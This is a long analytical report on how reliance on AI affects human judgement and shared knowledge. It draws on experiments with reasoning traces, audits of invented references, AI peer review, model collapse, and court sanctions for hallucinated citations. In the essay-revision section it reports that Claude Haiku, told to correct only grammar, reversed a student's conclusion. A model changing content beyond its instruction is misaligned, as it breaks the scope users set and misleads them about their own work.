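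Money helped somewhat. It made people ask for advice less often (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another). Among people with AI, it raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points and the share of questions they declined by at most 6. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would make money have less effect on how often people declined, but none of the three experiments showed this. Larger stakes might do more, since ten cents is very little compared with what a doctor or a lawyer stands to lose, but they might not. In experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure got rid of the effect.

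### What a reasoning trace adds

The AI in the film experiments gave only brief answers. A reasoning trace gives readers more to judge by, which might help them spot mistakes or might just persuade them that the answer is right. To test this, Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek's R1, and four of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow a solution but usually not enough to find one. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether R1 was right.

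The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
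| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column follows from the other two, since half the answers were wrong. The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, apparently because it left out a few participants.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only seeing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and they gave as many correct verdicts as people who saw both arguments. The description fits one-sided arguments better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, though they also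 raised it by 14 points for right answers. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but by smaller amounts.

The case for traces looks slightly stronger among participants who said they couldn't solve the problem, the group this experiment was mainly about. They judged 59% of answers correctly when shown a trace, 57% when shown both arguments, and 47% when shown the answer alone.

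Palod and colleagues report these differences without significance tests, and all of them are uncertain. Showing people arguments for and against an answer reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points, but a gap that size would arise by chance about three times in ten even if every verdict were independent. On the same assumption, the 15-point rise with traces would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because that rise is the largest of several comparisons and each person gave eight verdicts. Seeing any of the reasoning probably helps a little, but nobody scored far above 50%, which a participant would get by accepting every answer.

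Participants' ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it showed how the AI had reached its answer, and to whether their own verdicts were correct. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of R1's actual trace in 57% of cases. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they called it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often when they called it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). That fits Arcuschin and colleagues' view that traces are better for casting doubt than for confirming. However, participants rated the explanation after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

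### Why objections help with wrong answers

A model can write an argument for any answer. To produce the one-sided arguments, the researchers told a model to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was, so the existence of an argument was no evidence that the answer was correct. The argument's quality might have been evidence, but these readers were poorly equipped to judge it.

Objections give readers something to compare with the case for an answer. In one example, R1 had correctly worked out an integral. The model's objections were that someone might mistake an even function for an odd one, get a sign wrong, or forget to halve the result, which would give a value that wasn't among the options. The solution contained none of these mistakes. When an answer is wrong, an objection can point to the actual fault. A case for "8,051 is prime" might mention that 3, 7 and 11 don't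 divide it. An objection that the division has to continue up to 89 gives readers a specific reason not to accept the claim yet, even if they never try 83, which does divide it.

Some of the effect may come from people becoming more suspicious of all answers. Adding objections to the one-sided argument cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points, but it also cut acceptance of right ones by 6. The quality of the objections also depends on the model that writes them. Palod and colleagues had one DeepSeek model write about another's answers, and a model that shares the original mistake is unlikely to object to it. In earlier work that they review, people relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or inconsistencies in an explanation. Several other interventions reduced reliance on AI without making people better at knowing when to rely on it.

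### The flaws that readers miss

Some faults in an argument are much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about whether the behaviour in 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, was acceptable and give a verdict. They left some of the reasoning intact and put a single kind of flaw into the rest. Each of 800 people then read one example and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

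| Flaw in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers could spot a contradiction from the text alone and an invented detail by comparing it with the picture, but to notice a missing premise they had to know what should have been there. People reading about an unfamiliar subject may therefore miss omissions, which Park and colleagues found were the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced unprompted. Invented details would presumably also be harder to catch without the picture, since a patient, for example, has nothing to compare an invented drug trial with.

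A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but hardly changed agreement or trust. Contradictions and invented details each lowered trust by about a point on the seven-point scale, so Park and colleagues go too far when they say that users tend to equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. The readers who noticed flaws responded sensibly. But they had been asked to look for errors, so people reading an answer in the ordinary way may notice fewer.

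Better presentation makes a trace easier to follow, but not necessarily easier to check. Felder and colleagues turned raw traces into interactive diagrams, and 18 participants understood the model's strategy better and with less effort than they did from plain text. The diagrams would show a mistaken strategy just as clearly. Condensing a trace can also remove what a careful reader needs. Among Palod's participants who thought they might solve the problem given time, 62% of verdicts were correct with the full trace and 52% with a summary.

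### When deferring makes people more accurate

Overreliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants. People can also rely on it too little, and the experiments above mostly can't detect that, because the researchers made the AI wrong half the time or nearly always. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational.

Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a reader rejects a share m of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones. The chance that a rejected answer was right after all is

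p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × c).

Palod's participants who saw a trace rejected 25% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. If they judged a model that was right 90% of the time in the same way, they would reject 225 right answers and 46 wrong ones out of every 1,000. So 83% of the answers they rejected would be right. Their verdicts would be correct 72% of the time, and they could reach 90% by accepting everything. With these rates, ignoring their own verdicts gives better results whenever the model is right more than about 65% of the time. (In practice, people who used a more reliable model would probably learn to reject less.)

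The view that people should simply replace their own judgement with the model's, which Lange rejects, is strongest on subjects they can't assess. Adding their own judgement improves the result only if it contains some information about whether the answer is right, and on these subjects it contains little.

The case for deferring is limited because the p that matters is the model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. Suppose a model gets 95% of 950 ordinary questions right and 10% of 50 questions about film details. It scores about 91% overall, so deferring looks wise. But someone who defers on the film questions gets 5 right, while the participants in Marcoccia's experiments, at 27.5%, would get about 14 right on their own. A user who could tell the two kinds of question apart would defer only on the ordinary ones, but Karnatak and colleagues warn that users may not notice the difference.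 Remembering the film is a good reason to override the model, and a much stronger one than a vague feeling that its answer sounds wrong.

How reliable an answer needs to be also depends on the harm an error would do. An answer with an 83% chance of being right is good enough for choosing a restaurant but possibly not for choosing a drug, where a sensible threshold might be 95%. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence, and found that people overestimate accuracy when they see a model's default explanations. This exaggerated trust can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A reader who believes that a model is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 85%, will choose the same restaurant but will wrongly rely on the model's answer about the drug.

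When the threshold is higher than the model's accuracy, the reader should check the answer or decline to use it, but many people do neither. Yazan and colleagues found that reliance persisted even when people had fact-checking tools, and that some people always checked while others never did. In the health experiment that McVerry describes, nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option. Only those who checked came to trust the chatbot less, though they may have been more sceptical to begin with. An average level of trust can therefore hide the fact that some people check more than they need to and others too little.

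### Losing the skill to check

Delegating may be the best choice for each question and still make people worse at the task, because they stop practising it. The randomised trials mentioned earlier, in which AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working alone, are evidence that something like this happens. They can't show whether the loss lasts, because someone who has just had help taken away may do badly for lack of motivation and recover the next day.

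Most of the experiments in this section are too short to show whether prolonged AI use weakens people's judgement. The participants in the film experiments answered six questions, Park's read one piece of reasoning, and Palod's study took about 20 minutes. Marcoccia and colleagues infer from the effect of money that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but leaves their capacity intact. That is plausible for one sitting, but one sitting is too short to expect a capacity to fade. A proper test would measure people's unaided performance before and after months or years of AI use, and compare the results with those of similar people who did not use AI. Such people are getting hard to find because AI has more than a billion users.

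Among Palod's participants who saw only R1's answers, those who said they already knew how to solve the problem judged them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve it. This suggests that being able to do a task helps people judge someone else's attempt at it far more than any of the explanations did. However, the 80% figure rests on few verdicts, and people who know a subject may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

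More accurate models could make up for some loss of this skill. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and skilled users catch 80% of them, missing ten. If their skill fades until they catch only 46%, like Palod's trace readers, they miss 27. But if the model also improves and makes only 15 errors, they miss about eight, slightly fewer than the original ten. The users would then depend on the model staying that accurate, and would struggle to notice if it got worse. The harm also depends on who loses the skill. Most people can forget how to look for factors of 8,051 without much harm, but in Hardwig's chain of people who believe something on each other's word, someone at the end must still have the evidence.

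As a simple precaution, people can write down their own answer, or "I don't know", before looking at the model's. This gives them some continued practice at answering for themselves, and it would show them when they are about to abandon something they remembered. None of these experiments tested it as a remedy, and people have no time to do it when software displays an AI answer automatically, as in Marcoccia's last experiment.

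## How errors spread into shared knowledge

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, was editing a journal when someone submitted a paper citing an article Williamson had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching for the title and finding it in a different journal, with a volume number, pages and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. The two have written together, but not this article. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026), a growing number of papers cite it as a real source. Williamson suspects that AI invented it, though nobody has shown this.

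If a model did invent it, the reference could have spread like this. A student asks the model for sources on data in education policy, and it combines two real authors, a real journal and a likely title. The student could catch the error in a minute by searching for the article. If not, the reference goes into a paper, where moderators, referees and editors could still notice it. Once the paper is online, Google Scholar may list the cited article even though it does not exist. The next author who looks it up takes the listing as confirmation. An AI system that searches the web may then repeat the reference, and a developer may include it in another model's training data.

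In one hoax, some of the later steps actually happened. A research team made up a disease called bixonimania and, in early 2024, published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. Chatbots went on to present the disease as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax was revealed.

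### How invented references reach published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives. A cited title that matches nothing in the databases may be a typing mistake, so they counted as invented only the excess over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025, about 0.4% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, were invented, as were 1.9% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. They estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references across all four archives in 2025. The rate was still rising when the data ended, by which time reasoning models and AI search were in wide use. It is higher in papers whose wording suggests that AI helped write them. Most affected papers have a few invented references among many real ones, so rejecting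 a handful of fraudulent papers would not solve the problem.

Most invented references get past the people who could stop them.

| Where the reference is | Who could stop it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A manuscript sent to arXiv | Moderators | 79% get through |
| A bioRxiv preprint on its way to a journal | Referees and editors | 85% are still in the published article |
| A published article that an audit has flagged | The journal | 98% of articles stay uncorrected |

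The first two figures come from Zhao and colleagues. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a separate audit, gave the third to ThePrint. The 85% may be somewhat high, because some unmatched titles belong to real works missing from the databases, and authors have no reason to delete those. ArXiv's moderators also don't set out to check reference lists.

The two audits report very different numbers of fabricated references. Topaz's team found 4,046 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, over more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for the same archive in August 2025 alone. Topaz's count is probably too low, since it left out references without a PubMed identifier and, as Practical Neurology notes, the team did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. Zhao's estimate may include errors with other causes. But both audits found a steep rise.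 In Topaz's, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

People can spread invented references without AI. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) recounts how nearly 400 papers cited an article that the publisher Elsevier had made up to show authors how to format a reference. AI produces many more invented references, which appear in court filings as well as scientific papers. These are among the easiest errors to find, and it is much harder to detect when a real paper is cited for a claim it does not contain.

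### Checkers that make the same mistakes

One remedy is to get a second opinion, but this helps only if the second checker makes different mistakes. Take five checkers who are each wrong 10% of the time, and accept the majority's verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three err at once, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

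If all five checkers make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and four of them add nothing. If they share a single verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is wrong 5.4% of the time.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Some of this overlap is less worrying than it sounds, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key itself is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong together. But when one model was used to grade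 others, it was too generous to models weaker than itself, because it shared some of their wrong answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. If errors have correlation r, averaging k forecasts leaves a fraction r + (1 − r)/k of a single forecast's error variance. Averaging the three models' forecasts leaves 85% of the variance, so it is only slightly better than using one model. Averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 leaves 47%. This comparison may be unfair to the models. When an event with a 20% chance happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, so good forecasters' errors are correlated even if they share no bias. The figures for people also come from earlier research on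 other questions.

Both papers tested models that are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Five copies of a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time would do better than the five independent checkers above. But the copies all make the same mistakes, so asking another copy will not reveal them. Williamson's phantom article may be an example. According to an analysis summarised in Digital Humanities Now, such references combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. Two people who ask separately could therefore get the same invented reference, and each could take the other's as confirmation.

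### AI in peer review

Journals and conferences use several referees partly because one may notice what another misses. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can study what happens when some referees use AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. Detection software had classified 21% of them as AI-generated, a share that excludes reviews a person wrote with some help from AI. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which classified a smaller sample of reviews as either human or AI, warns that its percentages probably understate how many referees had such help.

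AI-written peer reviews emphasise different things from human ones. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared 9,000 of each, all of papers about language models, in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. The human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. The AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores on average (4.43 against 4.13). *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews mentioned originality less often at ICLR, a machine learning conference, but found no significant change at NeurIPS, a similar conference. Referees who use AI may differ from those who don't, and may have reviewed different papers, so AI may not explain all of these gaps.

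Baumann and colleagues also had AI systems review 60 of the papers. The AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human scores, but at 0.49 with each other. The low correlation with human scores is weak evidence against AI reviewers, because human referees hardly agree with each other either. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.20 between two readings of the same paper in 2026. The higher correlation among AI scores is more worrying, because the AI reviewers may agree for reasons unrelated to a paper's quality. When a model rewrote papers without adding new science, their AI scores rose by 0.45 points.

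Extra referees are less useful when they miss the same flaws. If three referees each independently miss a certain flaw half the time, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If two of them rely on the same model and so miss the same flaws, the figure is 25%.

Human review was already under strain. Arbuzov and colleagues used simulations fitted to ICLR's ratings to estimate that the chance of rejecting a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% in 2023 to 25% in 2027. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. They can't tell from their data whether AI caused this increase. Most of the loss of accuracy in the final year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

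AI looks more useful as an addition to human referees. AAAI, another AI conference, provided an AI review alongside the human ones in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. ICLR 2025 ran a randomised trial, covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which AI flagged vague or unprofessional comments in referees' reviews. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that 27% of the referees who received suggestions revised their reviews. Neither result shows that the conferences accepted better papers.

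### Models that learn from models

Developers train models on the same open archives that Zhao and colleagues audited, so a later model may learn today's invented references. A broader concern is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse over successive generations, losing rare facts first. If one document in 1,000 mentions a fact and the next model trains on 1,000 documents drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, every later model in the chain will lack the fact too. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) compares collapse to distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's output. Distillation can improve the second model, but repeating it makes models progressively narrower.

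Developers can prevent the loss in this example by keeping the original documents in the training data. Reasoning models improve by learning from their own attempts because an external checker determines which attempts to reward. The risk is therefore highest for unfiltered text on questions that have no answer key.

People can also be part of the loop. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members repeatedly average each other's beliefs and give a weight β to the answer of an AI that learns from those beliefs. In each round, the AI keeps a share ρ of its previous answer and takes the rest from people's current beliefs.

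Suppose people's first impressions of some quantity average 100, which is the best available estimate, but a few influential people pull everyone else to 110. An AI trained on the first impressions, weighted equally, starts at 100. If everyone listens to the same people in the same proportions, the AI eventually removes a share β/(β + 1 − ρ) of the error, where β is the weight people give the AI's answer and ρ is the share of its own answer the AI keeps each round. With β = 0.2, people end up at 103.3 if the AI keeps 90% of its answer, but at 108.2 if it keeps only 10%, because it then picks up most of their error before it can correct it.

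In practice, a developer doesn't know who influences whom, so it needs to weight people's beliefs in a way that works across many possible networks. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, no range of weights reliably improves learning across the networks they consider, but some weights do if it updates slowly enough. Separate AI systems that each learn from people informed about one topic improve learning in every case they consider. Replacing them with a single global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. The model assumes that people receive evidence only once, at the start, so it leaves out fresh evidence, which would give them another way to correct mistakes.

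### Narrower views and topics

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

A second test avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had been small and varied, but the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, reversed this conclusion by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

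Something similar may be happening to research topics. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Hao and others which found that AI raises individual scientists' output and citations but narrows the range of topics scientists study collectively. Credit may also be becoming more concentrated. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references have published 69% more on average than those named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also favour prominent authors. A narrower literature can still be accurate, but if the popular approach turns out to be wrong, fewer people will have been working on an alternative.

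### Settling questions that people had left open

In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Its staff used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing every book themselves. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses this as an example of ambiguity collapse, in which a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings and bypasses the people who would normally argue about which to use.

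Judges and committees often decide what words mean, but they usually give reasons, and others can appeal or disagree. There is no such procedure for a model's answer, which people tend to treat as final, and the model can apply the same reading everywhere. If 100 school districts each asked a committee, their lists would differ, and parents would see that the law was unclear. Those differences might disappear if every district asked the same model, and the question would then look settled. Developers can entrench the model's reading further by using its labels as the correct answers in a test for other models.

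Adding independent checkers does not solve this problem, because there is no single right answer to find. A model could instead list the possible meanings and let people choose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. They illustrate the harms with examples but do not measure how common those harms are.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Even accurate AI advice could erode shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge. People who work on their own case also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution online. They gain nothing from that contribution,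 so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work. In the model, AI gives advice about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge, E the community's total effort and λ the amount that each unit of effort adds. The world keeps changing, which adds uncertainty Σ² in every period, so

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ².

If λE = 1 and Σ² = 0.5, X stays at 1. If effort stops, X falls to 0.67, then 0.5, then 0.4, and keeps falling towards zero.

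When AI gives better advice, people gain less from their own effort, so they make less of it and general knowledge shrinks. This reduces the reward for effort further, because effort on one's own case is useful only when combined with general knowledge. If people's effort responds strongly enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears and people make worse decisions despite excellent advice. The best level of AI accuracy for society is therefore below the maximum, but better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

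The condition on effort is demanding. When general knowledge is already scarce, the model's equations imply complete collapse only if a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than about 4%. With a weaker response, knowledge shrinks but levels off above zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all alike and that its generations do not overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know. The main version also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show that if AI does add some, knowledge never falls to zero. This second version fits mathematics better, now that AI models prove new theorems. The main version is more plausible for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which has become less active as people take their questions to AI.

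### Does collective knowledge need individual understanding?

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also argues that reliable AI can weaken collective knowledge. Like Freedman, Hila stresses the reasons people can themselves give for their beliefs, and argues that models only pass on what others have already justified. When people stop looking for reasons, their beliefs become less justified, and if enough people do this, the community's knowledge becomes less justified too.

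Whether this follows depends on what the AI replaces. Someone who would have worked out the answer no longer learns the reasons for it, but someone who would have believed a neighbour or the first search result wouldn't have learned them anyway, and may now have a better source. Suppose that in a community of 1,000 people, the share of beliefs on some subject that are true rises from 80% to 95%, while the number of people who understand the subject falls from 30 to 5. Hila identifies the loss of understanding but doesn't show that it outweighs the gain in accuracy.

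The loss matters most if the source starts making errors. If each person who understands the subject has an independent 10% chance of noticing a new error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 96% with 30 people but only 41% with five. If all five rely on the same model to look for errors, the chance could be closer to 10%. The community needs enough people who understand the subject, and a way for their objections to reach everyone else.

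### When errors die out

AI can also help find errors. Topaz's team used it to tell fabricated references from badly formatted ones in an audit of 97 million references, far more than people could check by hand. Axiom Math's formalisation work, described earlier, found 96 errors in published papers. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that some academic search tools take every reference from a curated database instead of having the model write them. This nearly eliminates invented references, though the model can still misstate what a real paper found.

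AI can correct not only documents but also people's beliefs, as it did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. These gains could build on each other, because people who can check claims more easily are also better at choosing reliable tools. But the models in those experiments could also promote conspiracies, so the benefit depends on how developers and users instruct them.

Whether an error spreads depends on how many further copies each copy leads to. If later authors would copy an invented reference c times on average, and checks stop a share q of those copies, each copy leads to c × (1 − q) more. Suppose c is 1.5. If checks stop 15%, which is roughly what journals seem to achieve, each copy leads to about 1.3 more and the error multiplies. If they stop half, each leads to 0.75, and an original error produces about four copies in total, counting itself, before it dies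 out. At 90%, the total is about 1.2. (The 1.5 is invented, and most false references are probably never copied at all, but the Elsevier example shows how far one can spread.)

A journal could cheaply catch more invented references by looking up every title automatically, but this would not catch papers that misreport real sources. A checker may also stop fewer errors than its average accuracy suggests if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Correcting published articles reduces how often errors are copied, since people can keep copying a false reference for as long as it stays online.

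It also helps if people find out when a copied answer is wrong. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* discusses a model of Rogers' paradox. The paradox is that easy copying may not leave a population better off, because copying works only while others keep learning for themselves. In that model, AI brings a lasting benefit if people learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. A programmer can do this when copied code crashes, but a reader who copies a false reference may never find out that it is false.

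## Requirements to verify AI output

Courts, regulators and journals increasingly require someone to check AI output for errors such as invented references, which can keep spreading until somebody looks them up and removes them. Such a requirement has five parts: what to check, who checks it, whether they do so before or after anyone relies on the output, what standard the output must meet, and what the penalty is. The rule "Lawyers must review all AI output" specifies who checks and little else, so a lawyer who only skims a brief for typos arguably complies.

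| Requirement | What to check | Who checks | When | Standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida court rule | Legal authorities in a filing | Whoever files it | Before filing | Each exists and is accurately cited | Sanctions from the judge |
| Draft US evidence rule (not in force) | AI output offered without an expert | The party offering it | Before the jury sees it | Reliable methods, reliably applied | The judge excludes it |
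| Utah acne pilot | An AI's prescriptions | A physician | Before use at first, later afterwards | The physician's judgement | Presumably, loss of the state's approval |
| arXiv's policy | A submitted paper | Its authors | Before posting | No clear sign of unchecked AI output | A one-year ban |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | A high-risk system | Trained staff who use it | During use | Staff can understand, override and stop it | A fine |

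### How invented cases reach a court

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers with a limited research subscription used ChatGPT to find precedents for an injury claim against an airline. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the lawyers who had filed them submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

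The judge also attached one of the fakes to the ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, promptly imported its full text, with links to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the databases removed it within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented authorities. Only one other court has cited the fake case since, in a decision that disciplined another lawyer.

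Avoiding chatbots is not enough to prevent this. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in Britain cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-written answer. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering also hallucinate, at a rate of 17 to 33% according to a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer. Only 117 name the AI tool used. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 name products sold to lawyers.

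Large firms make the same mistake. According to freeCodeCamp, in April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI, filed a brief with more than 40 false citations, which the opposing lawyers caught. But about 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who may have no access to a legal database and no training in using one.

### The duty to check and the price of skipping it

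American lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before ChatGPT. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have some basis. One court, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, said this means AI users must make sure that cited cases exist and that the citations "accurately and fairly represent" the law.

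Some courts have added explicit duties. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring everyone to submit a certificate about AI use but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a certification duty on one firm for two years, after fining its lawyers $2,500 each and suspending them from practice before the court for six months.

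Penalties vary widely. In Vaquill's count of cases involving American lawyers, the median is $3,000 and the largest sum is $110,204, which may include the other side's legal fees. Courts often punish lawyers more for how they respond once someone spots the error than for the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed less than its $2,500 fine if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Some penalties are not financial. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes an Australian lawyer who apologised for false citations and still lost the right to practise as a principal.

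Fines of this size give lawyers little financial reason to check. Suppose a brief cites 50 cases, and looking each one up takes five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. The check costs $1,250. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and someone notices half the time, the expected fine for skipping the check is 0.1 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $150. (Everything here except the $3,000 is invented.)

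Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language for the ABA Journal, argues that sanctions on the lawyer who signed a filing still change behaviour, because insurance can't cover damage to a reputation. That seems right for lawyers, who also risk suspension. It applies much less to people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. For them, making AI output easier to check would probably do more than larger fines.

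### Have the cases fallen?

Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases in legal filings grew from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

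Some of this decline is probably not real, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. The database gained 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly counts for 2026 add up to only 1,390. So at least 250 or so of the added cases date from 2025 or earlier, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Late discoveries affect the fourth-quarter count most and explain less of the drop between the first quarter and the third.

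The rules probably did not cause the drop. Judges began issuing orders about AI in 2023, but *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) notes that the problem persisted despite those orders, ethics opinions and training courses. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that the number of affected filings was still growing from year to year despite sanctions. Florida's rule came too late to affect the drop, because a court usually rules on a filing weeks or months after receiving it. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which fits the timing, though the threat of sanctions may be one reason lawyers bought the tools.

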